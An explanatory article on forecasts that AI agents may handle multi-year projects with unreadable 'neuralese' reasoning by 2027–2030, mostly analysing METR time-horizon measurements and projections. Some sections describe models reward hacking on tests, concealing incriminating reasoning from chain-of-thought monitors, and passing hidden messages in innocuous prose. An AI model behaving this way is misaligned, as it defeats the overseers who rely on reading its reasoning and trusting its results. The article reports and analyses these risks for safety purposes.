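# When AI systems could carry out multi-year projects with unreadable reasoning: the forecasts and the 2027 to 2030 debate

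## What exactly is being forecast?

Some forecasters expect that between 2027 and 2030 AI agents will become able to carry out, on their own, projects that would take a skilled person years. They also expect these agents to do much of their reasoning in a form that people cannot read. Both expectations come from AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. The combination worries AI safety researchers because one way to check on an agent today is to read the text it writes while it works. If an agent ran a multi-year project without leaving such text, people would have much less to inspect, even though the agent would be doing much more than today's agents do.

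### Agents and their written reasoning

The forecasts are about large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and produce more text one small piece (a token) at a time. A forward pass is one run of the network, from input to next token. An agent is a model inside a program that gives it tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model picks its next step.

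A model can do only a limited amount of thinking in a single forward pass. Numbers move through the network's layers from first to last, and each layer can build on the one before. A network with 100 layers, for example, gets about 100 steps in a row before it must produce a token. If a problem needs more steps, the model must write down an intermediate result, read it back as input and start again from the first layer. People use paper to multiply two five-digit numbers for much the same reason. The text the model writes in this way before its answer or action is the chain of thought.

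*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from most of the leading AI companies and several safety organisations, describes this text as the model's working memory. In the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, information can travel from a late layer back to an early one only through written tokens, so any long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the text at some point. People can mostly follow the text because models learn to write from human language and use it in their reasoning too, but the design doesn't guarantee this.

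This makes a rough but useful kind of supervision possible. Korbak and colleagues report that when models exploit a flaw in a test or tamper with data, the chain of thought often contains plain admissions such as "Let's hack". A second AI system can read the reasoning and flag suspicious passages. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, found that such monitors did better than monitors that saw only an agent's actions, though leading models were not perfectly monitorable. In *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) rate the chain of thought as the most informative monitoring signal available today, but one under significant pressure.

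Korbak and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why a model might write out its reasoning. An ordinary Transformer has to do so on hard problems, but on easier ones it may only tend to, and further training could remove that tendency. How much safety the written reasoning provides therefore depends on how much the model can do without it.

### How long is a multi-year project?

The length of a "multi-year project" is measured in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working hours, that an AI agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa's organisation, METR, which tests what AI agents can do, counts a month as 167 working hours in a note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026). At that rate, a work-year is about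 2,000 hours and a three-year project about 6,000.

The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does not count solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. A better example is debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

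People often confuse this human time with the AI's own running time. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. If an agent worked ten times as fast as a human, for example, it would finish a 6,000-hour project in 25 days. Running time can also be longer than human time. An agent might spend a week waiting for a long computation to finish, on a task that would need only an hour of a person's attention.

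Unattended running time is a separate measure of how long an agent goes before someone has to answer a question, correct a mistake or approve a step, and a time horizon can't be converted into it. METR asks whether an imagined AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job with nobody there. METR says "there is no right answer" because its tasks include no back-and-forth with a human. I think most readers take "on their own" to mean with nobody there, but the forecast is based on measurements of something else.

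### What AI 2027 has in it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. Both halves of the forecast appear in the entry for March 2027. By then, thousands of copies of a model named Agent-2 are doing OpenBrain's research, and they make the breakthroughs that lead to its successor, Agent-3.

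One breakthrough is "neuralese recurrence and memory". Agent-3 still has a text scratchpad, but it can also pass the internal numbers from its last layers straight back to the early ones and keep reasoning without writing anything. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* estimates that neuralese could carry over 1,000 times more information per step than text. A token drawn from a vocabulary of about 100,000 carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, roughly the size of one internal number, whereas the network passes several thousand such numbers from layer to layer. Agent-3's long-term memory also consists of these numbers. Researchers who want to know what it is thinking must ask it for a translation or use limited tools for inspecting the network.

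Retellings often understate how conditional the claim about long projects is. METR had found that the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. AI Futures Project wrote that if the trend kept speeding up, then by March 2027 AIs could succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled human years. In the scenario, Agent-3 roughly follows that curve. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it but keeps its human engineers to manage them, because Agent-3 is still weak at deciding which research to pursue.

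The long-project half of the forecast extrapolates a measured trend, while the neuralese half rests on a judgement about engineering trade-offs. As of April 2025, the group knew of no leading company that had put neuralese into a frontier model, and guessed that training was the obstacle. During training, an ordinary model can predict every word of a known sentence at once. With neuralese, each step depends on numbers from the step before, so the model must process the sentence in order, which uses hardware inefficiently. The group expected better techniques to make neuralese worthwhile by April 2027.

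At publication, 2027 was the AI 2027 team's single most likely year, but its members' median dates were somewhat later. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), co-author Lifland said the team tried to get the big points right, then filled in specifics it knew were individually unlikely. Neuralese looks like one of those specifics, since the scenario lists substitutes for it. *AI 2027* also allows that the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly honest English, which would make the story "importantly different and more optimistic".

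### Splitting the forecast

It helps to treat the forecast as three claims:

1. AI agents can complete multi-year projects.
2. Leading AI systems do much of their reasoning in a form people cannot read.
3. Both are true of the same system.

The first two claims can each be likely without the third being likely. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to multi-year agents by 2030 and 50% to unreadable reasoning by then. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 30%, but it could be anywhere from 10% to 50% depending on how they are linked. The chance that one system combines them could be lower still, because different companies might build the long-working agent and the unreadable one. In AI 2027 the link is strong, because neuralese is part of what makes Agent-3 so capable. Someone who doubts that link can accept the first two claims and still reject the scenario.

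"Cannot read" also needs unpacking, because reasoning can become unreadable in ways that call for different tests.

The model may never write the reasoning down. Neuralese is the extreme case, but an ordinary model also does some reasoning inside each forward pass, and it may get better at this. Researchers can test how much a model can work out this way by stopping it from writing anything before its answer and seeing which problems it still solves.

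Or the model may write in a shorthand that people can't follow. Much of today's training rewards a model for correct final answers, whatever the reasoning looks like, and Korbak and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which language models trained this way drifted away from legible English. This failure is at least easy to notice, because a person can see that the text is gibberish and another AI system can score it for clarity.

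Misleading text is harder to catch because it reads well. Models trained to produce reasoning that looks nice may learn to leave out the incriminating parts or, as AI 2027 imagines, to pass messages to each other in harmless-looking prose. Such text would still score well for clarity. One partial test is to alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the model may not rely much on that text to reach its answers.

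### The milestones that forecasters use instead

Few forecasters publish a date for when AI systems could carry out multi-year projects. Most of the AI Futures Project's dates are for other milestones, which match the first claim only loosely.

The nearest milestone is Automated Coder (AC). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which the leading AI company, if it had to give up either its human software engineers or its coding AIs, would give up the engineers. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more exact definition, in which the AIs, working alone with 5% of the company's computing power, would get as much coding done as its human coders would without AI.

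An engineering department spends much of its time on tasks far shorter than a year. A company might therefore reach AC with agents that can handle a month's work at a time, as long as people still decide what to build. It might also fail to reach AC with agents that can finish a self-contained three-year project but can't work out the undocumented conventions of an old codebase. Time horizon is thus only a loose guide to AC, and the forecasters have revised how they connect the two. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought AC would require from three years to one. By August, Lifland and colleagues were unsure whether any finite time horizon corresponds to AC at all.

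Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) sets a higher bar. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In that November update, all of them expected SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Besides coding, SAR requires research taste, or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Since research programmes can last for years, an AI that met this bar could probably manage multi-year projects in AI research, but it might not be able to do so in other fields, such as law or bridge design.

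The meaning of SAR has also changed. The AI Futures Project's 2025 *Takeoff Forecast* required a SAR to match the best human researcher while being faster and cheap enough to run in many copies. AC replaced an older milestone, the superhuman coder, which the project's *Timelines Forecast* required to work at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer. Dates from 2025 and 2026 forecasts may therefore refer to different milestones.

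Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The AI Futures Project's test for this is whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Many of those jobs include projects that last for years, so TED-AI comes close to implying the first claim. The first claim doesn't imply TED-AI, because agents could complete multi-year software projects well before they could do nearly every remote job.

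None of these definitions depends on how the system reasons, so a company that replaced its engineers with agents that reasoned in plain English would still have reached AC.

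## How long a project can AI agents complete today?

As of November 2026, the best AI agents could complete software tasks that would take a skilled person about a working week, according to METR's time horizon estimate. This estimate is much less reliable than METR's earlier ones for tasks of minutes or hours, because of how METR calculates them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded.

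METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can. These contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Each task typically gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian. METR keeps only the successful attempts and combines their times with a geometric mean, which gives slow outliers less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long instead of two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR used an expert's estimate because it had no usable timings, for instance because too few people succeeded.

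The contractors start each task without prior context, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the codebase might need much less time.

Next, an agent tries each task six times, within a limit on running time and on the number of tokens it may use. METR records only whether each run succeeded, then fits a logistic curve, the standard S-shaped curve for probabilities, to the agent's successes and failures:

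ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time for a task and p is the agent's chance of completing it. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which is 0 when p is 50% and about 1.386 when p is 80%. A more capable agent has a higher α. Each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds by β, so a larger β makes the agent's chance of success drop faster as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives a 50% time horizon of 2^(α/β) and an 80% time horizon of 2^((α − 1.386)/β).

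Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks of each of four lengths. These results are invented:

| Human time | Successes out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 92 |
| 1 hour | 69 |
| 4 hours | 31 |
| 16 hours | 8 |

With t in hours, α and β are both about 0.81. The 50% time horizon is then 2^1, or 2 hours, and the 80% time horizon is 2^(−0.71), or about 37 minutes. No task in the example takes either 2 hours or 37 minutes, so the curve interpolates both horizons from the results on shorter and longer tasks.

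Real agents can have much flatter curves than this one. According to the first figures, from February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% time horizon of about one hour. So an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly two working days may be dependable only on tasks that take about an hour.

According to METR, an agent that completes tasks of a given length "half the time" falls somewhere between having even odds on every task and always solving half of them while never solving the rest. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the remainder. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's repeated runs at a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, whereas a curve that treats the runs as independent would predict about 60%.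 Rerunning a failed task therefore helps less than one might expect from the 50% figure.

### From an hour to a working week

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues, who found the seven-month doubling time, estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a little under an hour. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary from the same month, used the measure to explain why models that beat people on many tests were still of limited help in daily work. The models could do some tasks that take experts hours, but they were reliable only on tasks that take up to a few minutes.

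In January 2026 METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1. It enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also dropped 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. In this version, the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. The old version gave 165 days for the same period.

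Part of the difference between the doubling times of seven months and 131 days comes from their starting dates. The seven-month figure covers everything from 2019, while the 131-day figure leaves out the slower early years. When METR combined its old estimates for the earliest models with the new ones, the doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days. The choice of tasks also matters. In the revision, the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which steepened the line between them. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones, so the two task sets measure slightly different things.

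*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026. According to its full title, these capabilities, which are relevant to AI research and development, are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and open-ended tasks that require judgement, on which the models did worse.

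OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models reached about a work week (roughly 40 hours) on the longer tasks, presumably at METR's usual 50% success rate. This figure comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites the news outlet The Information for it and also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The time horizon grows tenfold in a year if it doubles every 3.6 months, about sevenfold if it doubles every 131 days, and a little over threefold if it doubles every seven months. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is poor evidence that progress sped up during 2026, because Time Horizon 1.1 already showed a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. The newest figure could be an acceleration or a slight slowdown, depending on which models go into the fit.

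Faisal also notes that most of the human completion times in the new collection are estimates. The older collection had the same problem with its longest tasks, but the size of the resulting errors is better known in that collection.

### Why the top of the scale is uncertain

The table below shows METR's 50% time horizons for six models. The first five rows come from Time Horizon 1.1, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), an essay by a METR researcher.

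| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

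For the first five models, the top of the interval is about three or four times the bottom. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top is more than twelve times the bottom, and the interval runs from less than a day's work to more than a week and a half of full-time work. Cotra writes, "I don't take the specific number literally".

Opus 4.6's limit is hard to measure mainly because the collection had few tasks it couldn't do. The collection held 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

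Suppose a stronger agent succeeds on 97, 92, 80 and 60 out of 100 attempts at the same four task lengths. Its success rate stays above 50% even on the longest tasks, which take 16 hours, so the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the tested range, at about 27 hours. Ten more successes on the 16-hour tasks would raise its time horizon to about 57 hours, although nobody has tested it on anything longer than 16.

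METR's longest real tasks were around 30 hours long. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added no more models before the November update.

The human times are least reliable in the same range. The original study ended attempts after eight hours, so it produced few human timings for longer tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more. The older version had timings for six of its 14 tasks of that length, so the revision more than doubled the number of long tasks without increasing the number that people had been timed completing.

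*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated how much errors in METR's human completion times could affect its results. People differ a good deal in how long they take over the same task. If METR's times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, every time horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. A further problem is that METR leaves out failed attempts. If one contractor finishes a task in six hours and three others give up, METR counts the task as six hours long, though most people would presumably need more. Taking failures into account raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. METR left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the length of the task.

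The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. This is expected because an error that lengthens all human times by the same factor raises every point on the chart equally and doesn't change the slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best contractors, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and time horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they do. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

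Agents also sometimes pass a test without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. This is called reward hacking. METR looks for suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review those runs and decide whether to change the scores. Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of these decisions could noticeably change a strong model's time horizon, as the ten extra successes did in the invented example.

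The choice of curve and the mix of tasks add more uncertainty. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) says the logistic fit is very sensitive to results on the easiest tasks. If a model fails a few of these, the curve becomes flatter, which lowers the 80% time horizon and raises the 50% one. For recent models, other reasonable curves lowered the 50% time horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% one by up to 100%. The mix of tasks at each length can shift time horizons by about a factor of two in either direction. Opus 4.6's time horizon was unusually sensitive to that mix. Excluding the public tasks, about 15% of the total, lowered its 50% time horizon by 40%, because it had scored so well on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems.

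Mistakes and noise also affect the estimates. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting, and two days later Cotra put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, down from the 14.5 hours first published. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes when METR ran it on the same tasks with different testing software, though METR found no large systematic difference between the two programs.

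None of this casts much doubt on the overall rise. The measured time horizon grew about 200-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and an error of a factor of two or three is small by comparison. That error matters much more to someone who wants to know whether agents can do a day's work or a week's, or who starts a projection from the latest point.

### Is each doubling equally hard?

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human lowers an agent's log-odds of success by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from 20 hours to 40. Nguyen and Fithian checked this assumption against the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks.

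They replaced the straight line in the formula with a spline, which is a smooth curve that can bend to follow the data:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The only firm constraint on f is that tasks never get easier as human time increases. Each AI model has its own α, but all of them share the same f, so f converts human time into difficulty the same way for every AI model. In a fuller version, Nguyen and Fithian also let individual tasks, and families of similar tasks, be easier or harder than their length would suggest.

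The conversion was close to a straight line over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

To check that the extra flexibility wasn't just fitting noise, the re-analysis divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves on four and predicted the results on the fifth. Both of its flexible curves beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of those time horizons moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models the straight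 and bent curves nearly coincide, so the recent time horizons stay about the same. The re-analysis also suggests that some of the apparent progress from 4 minutes to 15 was a fairly small improvement in ability.

Nguyen and Fithian's method gives each model an ability score (α in the formula) that does not have to be converted into hours. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how fast AI ability has grown on these tasks, even where its figures in minutes or hours are inaccurate.

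That is somewhat reassuring about the past, but the human-time label matters for longer projects because a "work-year" measures human time. Nguyen and Fithian's data stop at about 30 hours, and they see no reason why the near-straight line should continue beyond that. If it flattens again, agents that can handle a week's work would soon handle several months' work. If it steepens, the next few doublings would take much longer than the last few. A fit to shorter tasks can't show which will happen. The re-analysis also assumes that METR's tasks are representative and its human times accurate, so errors in those times add to the uncertainty.

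### How far is that from a work-year?

The evidence is strongest for tasks that take a person up to about a day of work. In a February progress report, METR (2026) says most of its original tasks took contractors eight hours or less. If estimates are accepted in place of measured human times, METR trusted its older task collection up to 16 hours, and the November update extends the range to about 40. Direct evidence of success rates therefore stops at tasks about a work week long, and the human completion times for tasks of that length are mostly guesses.

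A work-year (2,000 hours) is 50 times as long as 40 hours, and a three-year project (6,000 hours) is 150 times as long. Compared with 16 hours, a work-year is 125 times as long.

AI agents have completed some individual projects that are longer than their time horizon. Cotra mentions a web browser, a C compiler (a program that translates code in the language C into machine instructions) and a port of a large game, each of which would take one person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than most people expected. Cotra thinks agents could already do more than 100 hours of human work in early 2026 on projects specified this precisely. Such cases are hard to turn into a time horizon because a success rate has to include failures, which people rarely write about.

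Cotra also questions whether hours are the right unit for measuring how far agents are from completing large projects. METR's tasks are meant to be hard to split up, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts, and teams nearly always divide projects of several work-years. If large projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep a project of any size going, with some agents managing and others doing the tasks.

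Cotra guesses that breaking a long project into smaller tasks probably won't fully work, though it might for a surprisingly large class of software projects. People on a long project rely on a shared understanding of the whole that the task list doesn't fully capture. Cotra suggests that breaking up a six-month project so that nobody needed that understanding might itself take two months. At METR's 167 working hours a month, the planning alone would take about 330 hours, about eight times the work week that the best agents have reached.

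## When would the trend reach projects that take years?

If the time horizon keeps doubling about every four months, the best AI agents would reach even odds of completing a one-year project sometime in 2028, and the same odds for a three-year project between late 2028 and spring 2029. At the slower pace of 2019 to 2024, the dates would be the end of 2029 for a one-year project and the end of 2030 for a three-year project. Both projections run far past the longest tasks METR has tested, so they depend heavily on the trend continuing.

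### Counting the doublings

The arithmetic has two steps:

number of doublings = log₂(target time horizon ÷ present time horizon)

date = starting date + number of doublings × doubling time

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 167 times as long, or 7.4 doublings. If each doubling takes 4.3 months (131 days), the time horizon would reach a work-year about 32 months after that release, in October 2028.

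METR's November update gives a later starting point of about 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) lists that model among the releases of September 2026. From there, reaching one work-year would take 5.6 doublings, and three work-years (6,000 hours) would take 7.2. The table uses doubling times of 3.6 months (from the November update), 4.3 months (for models since 2023) and 7 months (from METR's original study).

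| Start | Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 1 work-year | April 2028 | October 2028 | mid-2030 |
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 3 work-years | October 2028 | April 2029 | spring 2031 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 1 work-year | May 2028 | September 2028 | end of 2029 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 3 work-years | November 2028 | April 2029 | end of 2030 |

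The newer starting point hardly changes the dates in the two faster columns, because the time horizon grew roughly on schedule in between. It rose from 12 hours to 40 in seven months, which is 1.7 doublings at about four months each.

The dates depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting time horizon. Lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 to 7 months delays the one-year project by about 19 months and the three-year project by about two years. If GPT-6 Astra's time horizon were 20 hours instead of 40, every date would slip by one doubling, or between 3.6 and 7 months.

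The formula can also be used to calculate how fast the time horizon would have to double to reach a given length by a given date. To reach three work-years by the end of 2027, it would have to double about every two months from September 2026. Doubling every seven months would be enough to reach that length by the end of 2030. Two forecasters who agree about what agents can do today can therefore still disagree about whether multi-year projects arrive in 2027 or 2030 if they expect different doubling times.

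Multi-year projects in 2027 would also require growth to speed up. Even a one-year project by the end of 2027 requires a doubling every 2.7 months. That is slightly faster than the 89 days (2.9 months) that METR found for models released since 2024, its fastest figure for any period that long.

### A fitted projection and its interval

Projecting from a single model relies heavily on one uncertain measurement. Malo and colleagues, who study whether companies will start building software instead of buying it, instead fitted a line to METR's results for many leading models. They used models released since 2023 and left out any with a 50% time horizon above 16 hours, where METR considers its older measurements unreliable. They estimated that the time horizon doubles every 129 days, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days.

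Their line reaches a work-week in December 2026 and a work-month (167 hours) in September 2027. A work-year is 3.6 doublings longer than a work-month, so the line would reach it around December 2028. This is a little later than in the table because the line passes below the newest measurement, which is already a work-week for a September model. A second line, fitted to models since 2019, doesn't reach a work-month until November 2028.

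To get a range of dates, Malo and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples from their set of models and refitted the line to each one. For the work-month, the middle 90% of dates ran from April 2027 to February 2028. The range for the work-year would be wider because small differences in slope add up over the extra doublings.

The interval covers only the uncertainty about which models are in the data. It leaves out uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks and, because every sample is fitted with a straight line, the chance that the trend bends. The chance of a bend is probably the larger omission for a date two years away. When Malo and colleagues fitted a line only to models from before February 2025, all eight later models had longer time horizons than it predicted, typically 3.6 times as long. If future models exceeded the current trend by a similar amount, time horizons would reach a work-year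 about eight months earlier.

### How dependable would the agents be?

The dates so far assume a 50% chance of success, and few companies would give an AI system a year's work at those odds. The longest time horizon in the Malo data, for a model released in April 2026, was 17.4 hours at 50% but 3.1 hours at 80%. The 50% horizon is 5.6 times as long, a difference of about 2.5 doublings.

If the ratio stays the same, an 80% chance of completing a three-year project comes 2.5 doublings after a 50% chance. From the September starting point, that means August 2029 at 3.6 months per doubling, early 2030 at 4.3 months and spring 2032 at 7 months. Malo and colleagues, who fitted the 80% time horizons separately, get later dates. Their two trend lines give an 80% chance of completing even a one-year project only in January 2030 and August 2032.

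Going from 80% to 99% would add further delay, and how much depends on when agents go wrong during a task. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent might run the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, with minutes counted in human working time. Each agent would then have a half-life, equal to its 50% time horizon h, and its chance of completing a task of length t would be:

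p = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 40-hour time horizon would complete 25% of 80-hour tasks and 6% of 160-hour tasks.

Later analyses, which Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reviews, allowed the failure rate to change during the task:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

Ord's original model sets κ (kappa) to 1, and a value below 1 means the failure rate falls during the task. One of these analyses put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and at about 0.37 for people. Ord changed his mind in 2026 and now thinks that agents' failure rates probably "systematically decline as the task goes on".

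A falling failure rate sounds like good news, but it cuts both ways. Compared with an agent that has the same 50% time horizon and a constant failure rate, an agent with a falling rate does better on long tasks and worse on short ones, because more of its failures come early. If κ is 0.6, the agent with a 40-hour time horizon completes 20% of 160-hour tasks instead of 6%, but only 74% of 10-hour tasks instead of 84%. Its time horizon at high reliability is therefore much shorter:

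| Failure rate during a task | 80% time horizon | 99% time horizon | Delay from 50% to 99%, at 4.3 months per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant (κ = 1) | 1/3 of the 50% horizon | 1/69 | 26 months |
| Falling slowly (κ = 0.9) | 2/7 | 1/110 | 29 months |
| Falling faster (κ = 0.6) | 1/7 | 1/1,160 | 44 months |

If agents have even odds of completing one-year projects in September 2028, they would complete 99% of them by late 2030 in the first case and by spring 2032 in the last. These dates also assume that κ stays the same as agents improve.

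Zhao argues that a time horizon curve can't show whether the failure rate falls as a task goes on, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of one hour and the rest have a half-life of 16 hours. Overall, the agent completes 73% of one-hour tasks, 58% of two-hour tasks, 36% of eight-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. The apparent failure rate per hour between eight and 16 hours is a fifth of the rate between one and two hours, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier tasks.

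Zhao also says that if the 80% time horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% one, METR's curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within a task. The model with a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours meets that condition.

Repeated attempts at the same task give more evidence on whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, four runs of a one-hour task carry as much risk as one run of a four-hour task, and requiring all four runs to succeed should cut the 50% time horizon to a quarter. In METR's data, the horizon shrank by a factor of only about 2.4, according to another analysis that Zhao cites. Zhao's own estimates gave no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. For five leading models in METR's older data, they suggested a rising rate, but in the newer data the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion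 times.

This has two possible explanations. Agents may become more likely to fail as they get deeper into a task, for example because early mistakes pile up. Or some tasks may be much harder for an agent than their length suggests, so that it fails them every time. Zhao thinks telling these apart would take experiments on the same task at several lengths.

The second explanation would make forecasts at 99% reliability especially fragile. If 2% of tasks at every length were beyond an agent, it would have no 99% time horizon, however well it did on the rest. A company that could recognise those tasks in advance might still get dependable work from the agent much earlier than the table implies. Another 2026 analysis that Zhao cites found that, even at 80% reliability, the time horizon for a typical task differed from the one averaged over all tasks by a factor of about ten, which is more than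 three doublings.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on such tasks. It also notes that the same model can complete longer tasks when developers improve the software around it, such as the code that stores notes or retries failed steps. This is another reason not to treat the failure rate as a fixed property of the model.

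### The case for faster doublings

AI 2027 drew on the idea of superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. One argument for it is that agents are learning to recover from their mistakes.

Suppose an agent makes serious mistakes at a steady rate and fixes 80% of them before they ruin the project. The other 20% limit its time horizon, the length of project it can finish. If a better agent fixes 90%, the unfixed share halves and the time horizon doubles. It doubles again at 95% and at 97.5%. If the share of mistakes fixed rises by 10 percentage points a year, the first doubling takes twelve months, the second six and the third three. After two years the agent would fix every serious mistake, and its time horizon would be infinite.

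The conclusion depends on the share of mistakes the agent fixes rising by a steady number of percentage points over time. The last few mistakes may well be the hardest to catch, such as a bad design decision that causes no trouble for months. If halving the share left unfixed takes equally long every time, the agent's time horizon grows only exponentially and never becomes infinite.

Even a mild speed-up moves the dates by months over seven doublings. If the first doubling after September 2026 takes 4.3 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, agents reach projects of one work-year in April 2028 and three work-years in August 2028. Those dates are five and eight months earlier than with a constant doubling time. The projected length becomes infinite in spring 2030, so this curve can't stay accurate for long. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, the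 dates are April 2029 and April 2030.

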